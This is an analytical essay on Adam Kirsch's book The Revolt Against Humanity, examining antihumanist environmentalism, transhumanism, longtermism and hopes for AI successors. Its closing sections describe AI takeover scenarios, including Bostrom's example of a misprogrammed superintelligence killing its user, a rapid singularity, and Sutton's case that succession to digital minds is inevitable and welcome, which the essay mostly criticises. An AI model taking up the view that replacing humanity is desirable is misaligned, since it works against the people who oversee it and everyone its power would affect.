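# Adam Kirsch on transhumanism, AI successors and antihumanism in The Revolt Against Humanity

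## Adam Kirsch and the argument of his book

Adam Kirsch is an American poet and literary critic. In January 2023 he published *The Revolt Against Humanity: Imagining a Future Without Us*, a short book about people who expect humanity to lose its dominant place on Earth and think it should. He puts them in two groups. Radical environmentalists hold that humans have ruined the natural world, which would be better off without them. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and some of them look forward to artificial minds taking our place. Kirsch calls the attitude he finds in both groups the revolt against humanity.

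Kirsch came to the subject from literature. He began his career at *The New Republic*, worked for years as an editor at *The Wall Street Journal*'s weekend Review section, and joined *The Atlantic* as a senior editor in October 2025. MediaPost reported in *'The Atlantic' Names Adam Kirsch As Senior Editor* that Jeffrey Goldberg, the magazine's editor in chief, announced the hire by citing Kirsch's four volumes of poetry, his seminars on American fiction and politics at Columbia University, and his essays for the magazine on subjects including stories about the apocalypse. None of these credentials is in computing or ecology, and Kirsch is open about that.

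The idea for the book came to Kirsch during the Covid pandemic. He told Coda Story (2023) that his physical world shrank to an apartment, and he noticed how little difference this made because he could do so much of his work and leisure online. The experience let him see how a future without physical bodies could come about, he told the John Templeton Foundation. In the book, he takes changes that many people are already living through and looks at "the most extreme and radical expressions of them". A life lived on screens connects more obviously to transhumanism than to radical environmentalism, which fills the first half of the book.

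Columbia Global Reports published *The Revolt Against Humanity*. In a letter to the book's readers, the publisher's director, Nicholas Lemann, describes the imprint as a news organization and says that a big idea can be news as much as a big event can. The book is short. The philosopher Ian James Kidd, in his review *The Revolt Against Humanity by Adam Kirsch*, counts six chapters in 104 pages, and Kirsch says that it is not a full exploration of the subject. The Atlantic ran an adaptation, *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, in its January/February 2023 issue, with the print headline "The End of Us". The American Scholar's author page *Adam Kirsch* lists another essay from the same January, "The End Is Only the Beginning", on the prospect that technology will turn our species into something more than human.

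OpenAI had released ChatGPT weeks before the book came out. Kirsch told Coda Story that summer that his material had become much more mainstream almost as soon as the book was published, first because of the chatbot and then because of the record heat, and that this shocked even him.

### What the words mean

Kirsch uses "humanism" to mean the view that human beings are the source of meaning and value. In Commonweal, the theologian Gilbert Meilaender quotes the book's description of the individual human being as "the source of all value". Kirsch says humanists especially prize freedom, reason and moral autonomy. In the essay, he adds that they think things might go on happening in a world without people, but pointlessly, as "a show without an audience".

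The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the present age, in which human activity is the main force shaping the Earth. The word comes from geology, though not all geologists accept it, as Kirsch told City Journal (2023). Scholars in the humanities are interested in how humans, once shaped by nature, now shape it. Human preferences decide which species thrive, so tree frogs may die out while cattle and chickens multiply. Kirsch also said that cows and chickens outweigh all other life on Earth, which is wrong, since plants alone outweigh all animals many times over. Livestock do outweigh wild mammals and birds. In the essay he borrows the legal scholar Jedediah Purdy's formula that "there is no more nature that stands apart from human beings".

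Anthropocene antihumanism, or antihumanism for short, is Kirsch's term for a conclusion that some people draw from this. They think that humanity has ruined nature, and that it would be good if humanity, or its civilization, disappeared. Ordinary environmentalists do not go so far. Kirsch's example is Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* warned of the dangers of DDT. Carson accepted the use of pesticides as long as the methods "do not destroy us along with the insects". She wanted people to survive along with everything else. An antihumanist thinks that it is too late for that, and that this is for the best. However, hoping for human extinction is very different from hoping for the collapse of industrial society, and David E. Cooper (2023), in *A World Beyond Us*, observes that Kirsch largely ignores the difference.

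Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, to the point of creating beings that are no longer *Homo sapiens*. Kirsch explained the motive to City Journal with the example of space travel. Human bodies need food and water and cannot survive the radiation of deep space, so people as they are will never go there. Human brains may be limited in a similar way, unable to grasp whole aspects of reality. Some transhumanists would therefore rebuild the body with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, or copy the mind into a computer. The result would be a posthuman, a being that descends from humans or is made by them, and has far greater abilities than they do.

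Others hope for AI succession, the replacement of humanity by artificial minds as the leading form of intelligent life. Kirsch described this to City Journal as the more recent and more confident school. Its members see these minds as the next stage of evolution. He told Coda Story that the new minds might take over "in a violent or benevolent way", and in the essay he describes them as demoting us to the rank we assign to animals, unless they find it more useful to wipe us out.

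### Two movements and one conclusion

Kirsch argues that antihumanists and transhumanists both expect human primacy to end soon and both think this is right. He says that these people do not see themselves as one movement and often want nothing to do with one another. Antihumanists blame science, technology and the rule of reason for the ruin of the planet, while transhumanists glorify all three. Yet Kirsch writes of the futures both groups describe: "They are worlds from which we have disappeared, and rightfully so." He told the John Templeton Foundation, more mildly, that both groups end up holding that there is nothing essential about the existence of *Homo sapiens*.

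People can expect humanity's end without welcoming it. Many fear a climate catastrophe or a machine takeover because they want humanity to survive. In his own essay, Kirsch describes transhumanists as waiting for superhuman AI "with hope or trepidation", and those who feel trepidation are not welcoming the outcome. A thinker must both expect humanity's end and welcome it to belong to the revolt, and some of those Kirsch includes meet the first condition much more clearly than the second.

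In Kirsch's account, the two groups disagree about meaning. Antihumanists believe that a universe without consciousness could still be meaningful. Transhumanists agree with humanists that it would be meaningless, because no one would be there to experience or understand it. But they don't think the minds that experience it have to be human. They think artificial minds might do better, because they would be free of human violence and hatred and perhaps more able to appreciate the wonder of the world.

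If humanity died out tomorrow, an antihumanist would think nothing of value had been lost, but a transhumanist would consider it a catastrophe, because humans are the only intelligent species we know of and would have left no successors. This is why transhumanists are so interested in existential risk, meaning any danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. On this issue they agree, at least for now, with everyone who wants people to survive.

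The line is less clear than it looks in the essay. Kirsch told City Journal that he also discusses thinkers who ask whether consciousness might exist wherever there is organized information. If it does, mind would survive the end of humanity, so someone who believes this need not claim that a mindless universe could have meaning.

Kirsch opens the essay with a contrast to show how unusual these ideas are. In *The Order of Things* (1966), the French philosopher Michel Foucault declared "man" to be a recent invention that was perhaps nearing its end, and imagined it vanishing like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. He meant the modern concept of "man", which he thought took shape in the 18th century out of new ways of thinking about biology, society and language. He expected another concept to replace it one day. Foucault found this a relief, in Kirsch's reading because it meant that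 people could remake their ideas and institutions, perhaps for the better. Philosophers often call Foucault an antihumanist too, but in a sense that has nothing to do with extinction. As Kirsch says, the face can only be redrawn if there are human beings to do it, and the people in his book contemplate a world without them.

Religious believers have also always expected the world to end, but as part of a divine plan or a cosmic cycle. Kirsch told the John Templeton Foundation that the idea that humans might simply go extinct, as the dinosaurs did, dates from the geology and Darwinism of the 19th century. He regards welcoming that extinction as new, and writes that even the most radical thinkers of the 20th century stopped short of this. Charles Rubin, in his New Atlantis review *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, thinks Kirsch overlooks some forerunners, chiefly the "deep ecologists" of the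 1980s, who held that all elements of nature are of equal value. Rubin grants that they seldom stressed their antihumanism as openly as today's writers do, so a weaker version of Kirsch's claim still holds. The attitude has become more explicit, though it is not as new as he suggests.

### Why a failed prophecy can matter

Kirsch argues that a prophecy can be significant whether or not it is accurate. He admits that it is tempting to dismiss people who forecast the end of human dominance, because nobody can check their forecasts until they come true or fail to. But he points to the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus tells his followers that some of them will live to see the Son of Man coming in his kingdom. That did not happen, at least in any straightforward sense, "but the promise still changed the world". Kirsch also mentions communism in passing as an example.

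Kirsch's two examples, Christianity and Communism, show that a prophecy can matter even if it is false, so the falsity of these predictions would not be a good reason to ignore the people who make them. But the examples don't show that this particular prophecy is likely to matter. Christianity and Communism come to mind because they spread, and there must have been a great many prophecies that failed and left no trace.

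Kirsch himself also points out a difference between the cases. *It's the End of the World as They Know It*, by Oliver Wiseman in the Washington Free Beacon, quotes him as saying that religions foretell an end in which we will be transformed, while extinction "implies that our disappearance will change nothing". Early Christians hoped for a place in the kingdom, and Communists fought for a society in which people would live. Antihumanists can't offer their followers any such future, though Kirsch thinks the appeal of self-sacrifice makes up for it. Transhumanists can at least offer immortality, so the comparison with religion suits them better.

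It is hard to tell how much influence Kirsch expects these ideas to have. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books thinks he does not try to argue that they have reached the centre of the culture or are likely to. That reading fits his remark in the essay that the revolt might never be a movement on the scale of Christianity, but not his later statement that it "has a great future ahead of it". When the interviewer for WhoWhatWhy's *Would the World Be Better Off Without Us?* remarked on how many people hold antihumanist views, Kirsch conceded that most of his subjects are fringe thinkers but said that their ideas were moving towards the mainstream. He pointed to young people who fear for the future and doubt whether it is right to have children.

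That is weak support. A couple who decide against having a child because they dread the world it would grow up in are worried about human welfare, which is nearly the opposite of antihumanism. Falling birth rates are not good evidence either, since they do not show what parents think about the planet.

Kirsch is more convincing about what form such influence might take. He told the John Templeton Foundation that governments trying to raise birth rates might face voters who want the opposite, and that transhumanists and antihumanists might agree on a world of 70 million people instead of 7 billion. The philosopher Nolen Gertz, also in Commonweal, attributes to him the stronger idea that the prophecies could fulfil themselves by persuading people to hasten the end. The example of Matthew doesn't support that idea, because the first Christians changed the world without bringing about what they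 had predicted.

### Neither for nor against

Kirsch began his conversation with City Journal by saying of the revolt, "I'm not arguing for it, and I'm actually not even arguing against it." He wanted to explore the ideas and the people who advance them. He later said that he was "not a science-tech writer" but "really a humanist", and that he approached the subject through belief systems, ethics and values. By "humanist" he seems to mean someone from the humanities, though his remarks elsewhere suggest that he is also a humanist in the philosophical sense.

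Kirsch told WhoWhatWhy that many of the scenarios in the book strike him as alien and undesirable, that he would not want to be a transhumanist, and that he hopes people will solve their environmental problems with clean energy. He also admitted to the John Templeton Foundation that he felt an "instinctive revulsion" at the thought of a future cut off from the human past.

Kirsch concedes that the revulsion will not stop anything. He told WhoWhatWhy that writing the book moved him slightly towards resignation, because the objections of people like him have never been effective and are not going to be. An objection can be right even if it fails to stop a technology. His claim is too sweeping as history, and two of his own examples count against it. He mentioned to City Journal that the ozone layer was starting to recover. It is recovering because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals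 destroying it. He also reminded WhoWhatWhy of the Chinese scientist who said he had genetically engineered human embryos and was condemned at home and abroad. Kirsch expects the taboo against this to give way in time, and it may, but so far it has had some force.

Reviewers mostly accept that Kirsch is fair. Wiseman calls him an "even-handed skeptic", and Lemann presents him as an observer of these ideas rather than a champion of them. Cooper finds more judgement in the book, because Kirsch compares and assesses the ideas as well as reporting them, and calls the celebratory tone of some antihumanists "outrageous". Gertz is more critical, arguing that Kirsch makes the views look more convincing than they are by leaving out basic criticisms.

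Some of this is due to Kirsch's style. He paraphrases his subjects from their own point of view, as a critic might paraphrase a novel, and after a sentence or two he tends to drop the "transhumanists believe". In the Atlantic essay, a passage that starts with those words soon describes "us" as understanding that "the brain itself is a computer made of organic tissue". Gertz quotes the same idea from the book as something Kirsch repeats without evidence. Kirsch could equally be voicing the transhumanists' view, and the wording does not settle which. The interviews are a safer guide to what he believes himself.

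## Antihumanism and the wish for a world without people

Kirsch traces antihumanism to *The End of Nature* (1989), by the environmental writer Bill McKibben. McKibben warned of melting glaciers and superstorms, but Kirsch thinks his real subject was the idea of nature. People had always thought of nature as a world that existed before them and did not depend on them. McKibben argued that this idea was about to die out, "just like an animal or a plant", because human activity now reached everywhere. Kirsch points out in The Atlantic that plastic has reached even the ocean floor. Jedediah Purdy took up McKibben's theme in *After Nature* (2015).

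Kirsch considers this a spiritual loss as well as a practical one. For people who no longer believed in God, nature could still be something vast and strange that humbled them. Mark O'Connell, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, notes that Kirsch compares the loss to Nietzsche's idea that humans killed God.

Kirsch next argues that ordinary goods turn into harms. A nuclear war would come from hatred and violence, which everyone already calls vices, but environmental ruin comes just as much from prosperity, comfort and having children. The Bible forbids killing and commands people to be fruitful and multiply, and Kirsch points out that these commandments used to be compatible. But if each new person uses up what other species and later generations need, multiplying starts to look like a form of killing. Whatever people gain, nature loses, and Kirsch counts soil, stones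 and water as part of nature along with animals.

Antihumanists conclude that nature can recover only if humanity, or at least its civilization, disappears. In *The End Is Only the Beginning*, in The American Scholar, Kirsch compares humanity to a climber on a crumbling ledge. The obvious way out is to climb back down to a world with fewer people who use less. Antihumanists doubt that people can do this, and suspect that we were heading for the ledge from the time we began farming and using fire. The remaining possibility is a fall, and they don't consider it a tragedy if nobody survives.

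The claim about nature is overstated. As Rubin observes in The New Atlantis, people who predict environmental disaster usually believe that nature is powerful enough to harm us if we meddle with it. Humans can influence nature everywhere without controlling it. Carbon emissions may make a hurricane worse, but nobody can steer one. The claim about prosperity also depends on how people become prosperous. Heating a house with coal does more damage than heating it to the same temperature with wind power.

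Someone who accepts both claims still needs a reason to put nature before people. *The Environmentalist Revolt against Humanity*, a review in Mises Wire, asks why we should sacrifice ourselves for plants and animals, and why it should matter to us if natural things have value in themselves. People care about many things that bring them no benefit, so antihumanists may be able to answer this. But they also need to show that the value of nature outweighs all of human life, which is much harder. Purdy does not try to show this, and according to Kidd he wants curbs on corporate power and greater equality, which are aims for a society that still includes people.

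### Why Kirsch thinks environmentalists are trapped

Kirsch thinks that environmentalists who want to save both nature and humanity face a dilemma. More than seven billion people need food, shelter and warmth, and O'Connell quotes Kirsch as saying that "it is simply impossible to climb down" from the technology that provides them. In Kirsch's view, we have to go further into the Anthropocene and hope that it leads to a green world. Cooper names the biologist E. O. Wilson and the writer Naomi Klein among the environmentalists Kirsch has in mind. They have to call for dramatic interventions in technology, the economy or society that extend human management of the planet. Rubin agrees that "green tech" and sustainable agriculture usually give people more power over nature.

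According to Kidd, Kirsch also expects the world to miss even modest climate goals and sees limiting human appetites as the ultimate political challenge.

The trap is worst for environmentalists who value nature because it is independent of us, since every new intervention makes it less so. Someone who wants living forests and a stable climate has less to worry about. A farmer who grows more food on fewer fields controls those fields more tightly, but can let the rest go back to woodland. Kirsch's argument works against the wish for an untouched planet, but many environmentalists do not share that wish.

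### Benatar and MacCormack

Two of the thinkers Kirsch discusses want people to stop having children so that the human species dies out, but they disagree about why.

David Benatar is a South African philosopher and the best-known defender of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm to the person who is born. His main argument compares pain and pleasure. Suppose a couple decide not to have a child. The child would have suffered some pain, and Benatar counts the absence of that pain as good, even though nobody exists to enjoy it. The child would also have had pleasures, but he says their absence is not bad, because nobody exists to miss them. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, so even a very happy life harms the person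 who lives it if it contains any pain.

Benatar thinks this explains why people are sad about suffering in distant places but not about an uninhabited island where happy people might have lived. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* describes a reply from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who treats pain and pleasure alike. He suggests that if nobody exists, the absence of pain is merely not bad and the absence of pleasure is merely not good. On that view, a happy life can be worth starting. Benatar also argues that people overrate their lives because they remember good experiences better than bad ones. He counts even small discomforts, such as being too hot or too cold, among the bad ones. O'Connell replies that when he is cold, he can put on a sweater.

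Benatar's argument covers every creature that can feel and does not depend on ecology, so it is very different from wanting people to make room for nature. He writes that the way to minimize unhappiness is to have no people "or other conscious beings". If wolves and deer flourished after the last human died, he would still think each of them had been harmed by being born.

Kirsch told City Journal that Benatar's opposition to having children is also meant to protect the environment and other species. Benatar does not argue this in the book Kirsch quotes, but the claim has some basis in a later paper. In *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, Benatar (2015) argues that we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of harm. Some of this harm comes from environmental destruction, but the victims are humans and other animals, not inanimate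 nature.

Kirsch also quotes Benatar as calling concern about a future without humans a symptom of "human arrogance" or "misplaced sentimentalism". This fits Benatar's 2006 book, where he finds nothing regrettable about such a future. He worries more about how humanity would reach it, because a shrinking population might make life worse for the last people. He also expects to have little influence, and predicts in the preface that procreation will continue "undeterred". He therefore wants extinction but does not say that it is near, whereas Kirsch's revolt requires both the wish and the prediction.

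Patricia MacCormack, a professor of continental philosophy at Anglia Ruskin University, fits much better. Her book *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020) calls for an end both to the belief that humans are exceptional and to the human species. She wants everyone to stop having children and to stop using animals for any purpose. Anglia Ruskin University's *Manifesto sets out radical solution to the ecological crisis facing the Earth* (2020) describes the end of the species as a gradual phasing out of human life. Zsófia Novák, in the review *If the world is dystopic, why fear an apocalypse?* (2021), reads MacCormack as wanting this end to be slow and voluntary, and wanting the people who remain to care for one another and for other creatures.

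Kirsch quotes MacCormack as calling the death of the human species the most "life-affirming" event that could free the natural world from oppression. Other passages in her manifesto support his reading. She describes the book as "optimistic and life-affirming", and Alexander's *The Ahuman Manifesto by Patricia MacCormack* quotes her as calling the death of the species "a necessity for all life to flourish". She also writes of advocating suicide and euthanasia. Novák rejects the interpretation that this is a call for mass death, because MacCormack does not think that anyone should kill people without their consent.

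Kirsch's own judgement is plainest here. He calls the tone of MacCormack and others like her outrageous. MacCormack is "deeply saddened" that plague and war have never wiped us out. Her regret is also hard to square with voluntary extinction, because plague and war kill people who have not agreed to die. Cooper says that Kirsch prefers Benatar's sober logic. Still, Kidd reports that Kirsch sides with the theorist Claire Colebrook, who thinks that human brutality makes the case for extinction worth hearing. Kirsch doesn't expect the case to succeed, because people are as selfish as its supporters say.

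Novák's more serious complaint concerns MacCormack's claim that her proposal is the opposite of eugenics because she would have all humans neutered. MacCormack also describes the proposal as inoculating the Earth against "the virus of humans", however, and she treats all reproduction as the same. That ignores the difference in responsibility between people who did most to damage the climate and people who did little but already suffer from the damage.

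### Thinkers who do not want extinction

Paul Kingsnorth calls himself a "recovering" environmentalist. He objects to mainstream environmentalism because it tries to make industrial civilization last longer. He and Dougald Hine wrote the manifesto of the Dark Mountain Project, a loose group of writers and artists who expect that civilization to collapse. In it, they say they do not believe that everything will be fine, and are "not even sure" that they want it to be, if being fine means more of what people now call progress.

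Mises Wire quotes Kirsch as saying that if Kingsnorth must choose between nature and humanity, he chooses nature, "with full awareness of where such a decision may lead". This choice is conditional, and while Kingsnorth may accept the risk of extinction, he welcomes only the end of a way of life. O'Connell similarly says that even at its gloomiest, Dark Mountain opposes modern industrial society more than it opposes the species. Kidd gives the example of Rupert Read, a British philosopher who says that this civilization is finished but that a better one might follow.

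However, if billions of people stay alive only because of industrial technology, as Kirsch's argument about the trap implies, many of them would die in a collapse. Anyone who welcomes the collapse has to account for those deaths, even if humanity survives.

In practice Kingsnorth recommends only withdrawal, moderation, and care for a particular place. Kirsch approvingly quotes his remark that "action is not always more effective than inaction", and Cooper suspects that Kirsch shares Kingsnorth's longing to escape an ugly world. Randall (2023), in *Trans Antihumanism*, doubts that antihumanism can survive for more than a generation or two, because despair and disgust are too exhausting. Kingsnorth's way of living may last longer than an angrier antihumanism, since someone who has retreated to look after a piece of land need not feel despair or disgust very often.

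The philosophers of object-oriented ontology are even further from wanting extinction. An ontology is an account of what exists, and theirs treats everything, from a person to a rock, as an object. Graham Harman, one of the best known, says that every nonhuman object has an "inwardness that can never fully be grasped". He means that there is more to any object, even a rock, than anyone can know or use, not that a rock has a mind like ours. Timothy Morton belongs to the same school.

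Jane Bennett, a political theorist with related ideas, describes seeing trash in a Baltimore storm drain. The glove, the dead-looking odds and ends and the rat beside them suddenly seemed to "shimmer and spark". She suspects that people find it easier to destroy the Earth when they think of matter as dead, and she hopes that seeing matter differently would lead them to destroy less. This hope depends on people behaving better and doesn't require them to disappear.

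Rubin explains why Kirsch includes these philosophers anyway. If everything has an inner side, human extinction would remove only one kind of inwardness, so we might face it more calmly. But facing extinction calmly is not the same as wanting it. O'Connell says that object-oriented ontology is antihuman only in the sense that Buddhism is, because Buddhists deny that there is an unchanging self. MacCormack dismisses as "tedious" the kind of philosophy in which "a chair is no different to a cow or a human". Alexander thinks this is unfair, since these philosophers say that all things are equally objects, not that all objects are equal. Either way, MacCormack wants humans gone for the sake of living things, and a philosophy that puts chairs on the same footing as living things doesn't support her case.

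### How far the category stretches

O'Connell thinks Kirsch stretches the concept of antihumanism almost too far, and he is right about the object philosophers, Harman, Morton and Bennett. They fit Kirsch's description in The Atlantic of antihumanism as a rejection of humanity's role as "Earth's protagonist", but not his claim that antihumanists welcome our self-destruction. MacCormack fits both. Kingsnorth fits the second only if the end of industrial civilization counts as self-destruction, and Benatar wants humanity to end for his own reasons. The Kirkus reviewer goes too far the other way by saying that the main aim of thinking about the Anthropocene is a better humanity. That is true of Bennett, but not of anyone who wants humans to stop having children and die out.

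Kirsch also overestimates how many people share these ideas. He cites Richard Powers's novel *The Overstory* (2018), in which some of the environmental activists consider trees superior to people. The novel won a Pulitzer Prize, and Kirsch takes its success as a sign that the reading public is embracing antihumanism. O'Connell objects that what characters say is probably an even worse guide to readers' beliefs than to the author's. People read novels about murderers without approving of murder, so finding out what readers of *The Overstory* think about human extinction would require surveying them.

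Kirsch would have had a much clearer story if he had traced antihumanism from the deep ecologists of the 1980s to MacCormack. Rubin accuses him of overlooking the deep ecologists, who followed the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss. One of them, Bill Devall, imagined Sasquatch, the legendary ape-man of the North American forests, as a more mature kind of human and a "future primal being". The deep ecologists knew that animals eat one another and that nobody could apply their principle of equality perfectly, so they built coalitions and looked for ways to live with less technology. Novák finds that MacCormack draws heavily on their ideas. She has kept their belief in equality but dropped their willingness to compromise.

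A deeper problem, Cooper suggests, is that antihumanists may be as human-centred as the people they criticise. He describes how the founder of a Daoist church in the United States, when asked about the ecological crisis, answered, "I do not see a crisis." If roaches and rocks matter exactly as much as people and pandas, the Anthropocene is just the latest episode in the planet's history, and only someone with preferences can call it ruin.

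This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have no preferences among things. It does not work against Benatar, who objects to suffering wherever it occurs, and it is weaker against MacCormack, who openly cares more about cows than about chairs. A judgement is also not human-centred just because a human makes it. A person can see that poison in a river is bad for the fish, even if it doesn't affect any human interest.

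## Longtermism, transhumanism and the case for AI successors

Like Kirsch, the Australian philosopher Toby Ord uses the image of the crumbling ledge, and he wants humanity to keep climbing. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He thinks technology has made people powerful enough to destroy themselves before they are mature or coordinated enough to avoid it. If they get past this danger, he expects them to have trillions of years ahead, in which they could settle other worlds and flourish in ways that nobody alive can comprehend.

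In The American Scholar, Kirsch says there is one catch, "and it lies in the word *us*". Human bodies and minds are too limited for most of what Ord describes, so whoever enjoys it will probably not be human. Ord accepts this, writing that reaching our full potential "would likely involve us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". He says he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish, not for being *Homo sapiens*.

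Kirsch therefore calls Ord a transhumanist, and adds that Ord was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Kirsch considers the world's leading centre of transhumanist thought. The label is fair on a broad definition. But Kirsch also says that transhumanists believe *Homo sapiens* is "doomed to disappear" and find this wonderful, and the passages he quotes from Ord don't go that far. Ord says "likely", and he writes of us being transformed, not replaced. Our apelike ancestors became human gradually, and our own descendants might change in the same way. The thinkers in Kirsch's revolt expect human dominance to end soon, whereas those passages give no date for the transformation, and Ord's urgent concern is the one-in-six risk.

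### Fear of dying out too soon

Kirsch argues in The Atlantic that transhumanists fear extinction only if it comes before we have made our successors. He cites Nick Bostrom, whom he regards as the leading academic philosopher of transhumanism. Bostrom's definition of an existential disaster gives Kirsch's claim some support. Bostrom (2009) describes it as an event that would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The definition doesn't mention *Homo sapiens*, so it would not count human extinction as a disaster if we left behind minds that flourished.

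However, Bostrom does not think every successor would be acceptable. The paper Kirsch cites, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), includes a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could come to a sudden end. In his example, someone asks such a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine is a very intelligent successor to humanity, but Bostrom still counts the outcome as a catastrophe.

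His other categories support the same conclusion. In a later talk, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*, he uses "shriek" for a future in which some limited form of posthumanity exists but falls far short of what was possible. So Kirsch is right that Bostrom can accept a future without *Homo sapiens*, but Bostrom also fears getting the wrong posthumans.

Kirsch makes a smaller mistake about the paper's "whimpers". He describes them as futures in which humanity survives but achieves very little, for instance because it uses up the planet's resources. Bostrom calls that a "crunch", in which human life goes on but can never develop into anything greater. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually loses the things we value.

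Some transhumanists want to improve human beings because they fear that AI will replace them. In The New York Review of Books, O'Connell gives the example of Elon Musk, who launched Neuralink to make implants that connect brains to computers. Its long-term aim was "symbiosis with artificial intelligence", because Musk thought superintelligent machines might otherwise make people obsolete or kill them. He may be wrong about the remedy, but he is trying to prevent AI succession.

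### Longtermism and the size of the future

Kirsch does not use the words "longtermism" or "effective altruism" in the two essays he adapted from his book, although Ord is closely connected with both. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in Radical Philosophy, credits Ord and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, with founding the movement. Its early causes included poverty and the treatment of farm animals. Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, grew out of effective altruism.

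Bostrom reached similar conclusions by similar reasoning. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* traces both sets of ideas to utilitarianism, which judges actions by their outcomes, and to expected value. To find an action's expected value, you multiply how good each possible result would be by how likely it is, and add up the products. A very small chance of a very large benefit can therefore outweigh a certain but modest benefit.

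The benefit here is the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could reach and use. Kirsch compares it to a university's endowment. A university turns money into knowledge, and transhumanists see humanity's function as turning the cosmic endowment into "computronium", a half-joking name for any material that can store and process information. Charles Rubin notes in The New Atlantis that Kirsch omits some wilder versions of this idea. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots and superhuman AIs to convert living as well as dead matter, and perhaps to simulate the natural world they had absorbed.

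Kirsch writes that, by Bostrom's calculation in *Superintelligence* (2014), a computer built from the whole endowment could perform at least 10⁸⁵ operations a second. He has mistaken a total for a rate. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of the relevant chapter, gives the figure as 10⁸⁵ operations altogether, enough to emulate 10⁵⁸ human lives at 10²⁷ operations per complete life.

By a rough estimate, Kirsch's figure for operations per second is too high by a factor of more than 10²². Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* puts the number of reachable stars at about 4 × 10²⁰ and assumes that each could power about 10⁴² operations a second, which gives a total of about 4 × 10⁶². Kirsch compares his figure with the speed of Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer of 2020, which ran at roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The corrected rate is still more than 10⁴⁵ times Fugaku's, so the error doesn't undermine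 his point about the scale of transhumanist ambition.

The total also explains why longtermists care so much about existential risk. A precaution that lowers the chance of losing all those lives by one in a billion billion has an expected value of 10⁴⁰ lives, while only about 10¹⁰ people are alive today. David Benatar would reject the first step of this calculation, because he thinks nobody loses anything by never being born. Other people may doubt that anyone can estimate so small a probability. And the figure of 10⁵⁸ counts simulated people living on computers, so it holds only if a computer can contain a person.

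### Copying a mind and building a better one

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and popular transhumanist author, thinks that a mind can move from neurons to silicon. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he calls himself a "patternist", someone who views "patterns of information as the fundamental reality". Kirsch's examples of such patterns include DNA, computer chips and the letters on a page. The ink in a book matters only because of how it is arranged, so a reader loses nothing if the same words appear on a screen. Kurzweil reasons that if a mind is a pattern in the brain, it should also be able to survive a change of material.

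Mind uploading would be one way to make the move. A scanner would record the state of every connection between the neurons in a brain, and a computer would run the same pattern. Randal Koene, a Dutch neuroscientist, writes that people in this form could keep backups of themselves. Commonweal quotes Kirsch on "laser porting", which would send a mind across the galaxy at the speed of light, though something would first have to travel there more slowly to build a receiver.

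Koene's backups raise a problem for patternism. If a scanner copies a woman's brain without harming her, there will be two minds with her memories, one in her head and one in the computer. They will soon have different experiences and may disagree. If someone then threatens to kill the woman, the copy's existence will not comfort her. The pattern may be enough to make another mind just like hers, but it doesn't follow that she would survive as that mind.

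Transhumanists also hope for artificial general intelligence, a computer mind that could learn about any subject instead of a single one such as chess. As Kirsch explains it, even a crude version could work on designing AI and improve itself. The improved version would be better at making further improvements, and so on, until it surpassed all human beings put together. Transhumanists call this the singularity. Bostrom thinks it is reasonable to worry that humanity could lose its position as the most intelligent species within "an hour or two", before the machine's makers noticed.

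Kurzweil says that electronic circuits are more than a million times faster than the switching in a mammal's brain. O'Connell quotes Kirsch's calculation that an AI exactly as intelligent as Einstein could therefore think "about 2,739 years' worth of Einstein's thoughts in one day". The figure is a million days converted to years.

But Kurzweil's figure is for the speed of a switch, and Kirsch applies it to the speed of thought. Billions of neurons in a brain work at the same time, and a computer has to match all of them at once, at electronic speed, before it can think a million times faster. Einstein also needed evidence from observation. He published his general theory of relativity in 1915, but astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to test its prediction about the bending of starlight, and faster thinking would not have made the eclipse come sooner.

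### Why human goals should prevail

Kirsch thinks AI is most radical in making people ask why their own goals should win out over those of other minds. He accepts that anyone alive during a takeover by AI would be worse off, but he suggests that a world of nonhuman minds might be morally better, with less cruelty and waste. He also suggests that our preferences might not count at all, because we might be like God, who gave humanity free will and so lost the right to intervene when his creatures made mistakes.

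The suggestion about cruelty relies on human goals, since people are the ones who think a less cruel world is better. An AI that cared about something else entirely might produce more cruelty. The only way to make a kinder successor likely would be to give it values we recognize as good, so some of our goals would prevail after all. Rubin describes another possibility the book raises, that we would appreciate a world run by AI no better than a spider monkey could appreciate New York. In that case we would have no grounds for calling that world an improvement.

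The comparison with God has a similar weakness. Even if a creator should not interfere with free beings once they exist, he can still decide what sort of beings to create, or whether to create any. People now face that decision. Transhumanists have a further reason to be careful, because they hold that a universe without minds to experience it would be meaningless. By that standard, a universe taken over by AIs that were not conscious would be meaningless, however intelligent they were.

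AI researchers and executives have argued about this openly. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital minds or enhanced humans is inevitable. He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain power and resources. He said that people could choose to see these minds as their offspring and be proud of them. Even if all of Sutton's premises are true, they show only that succession will happen, not that anyone should welcome it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI took the other side in November 2026, when The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence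 than surrender human control. They did not rule out superhuman AI, but proposed that companies agree on limits to how far it may exceed human ability and pass each limit only with adequate safeguards.

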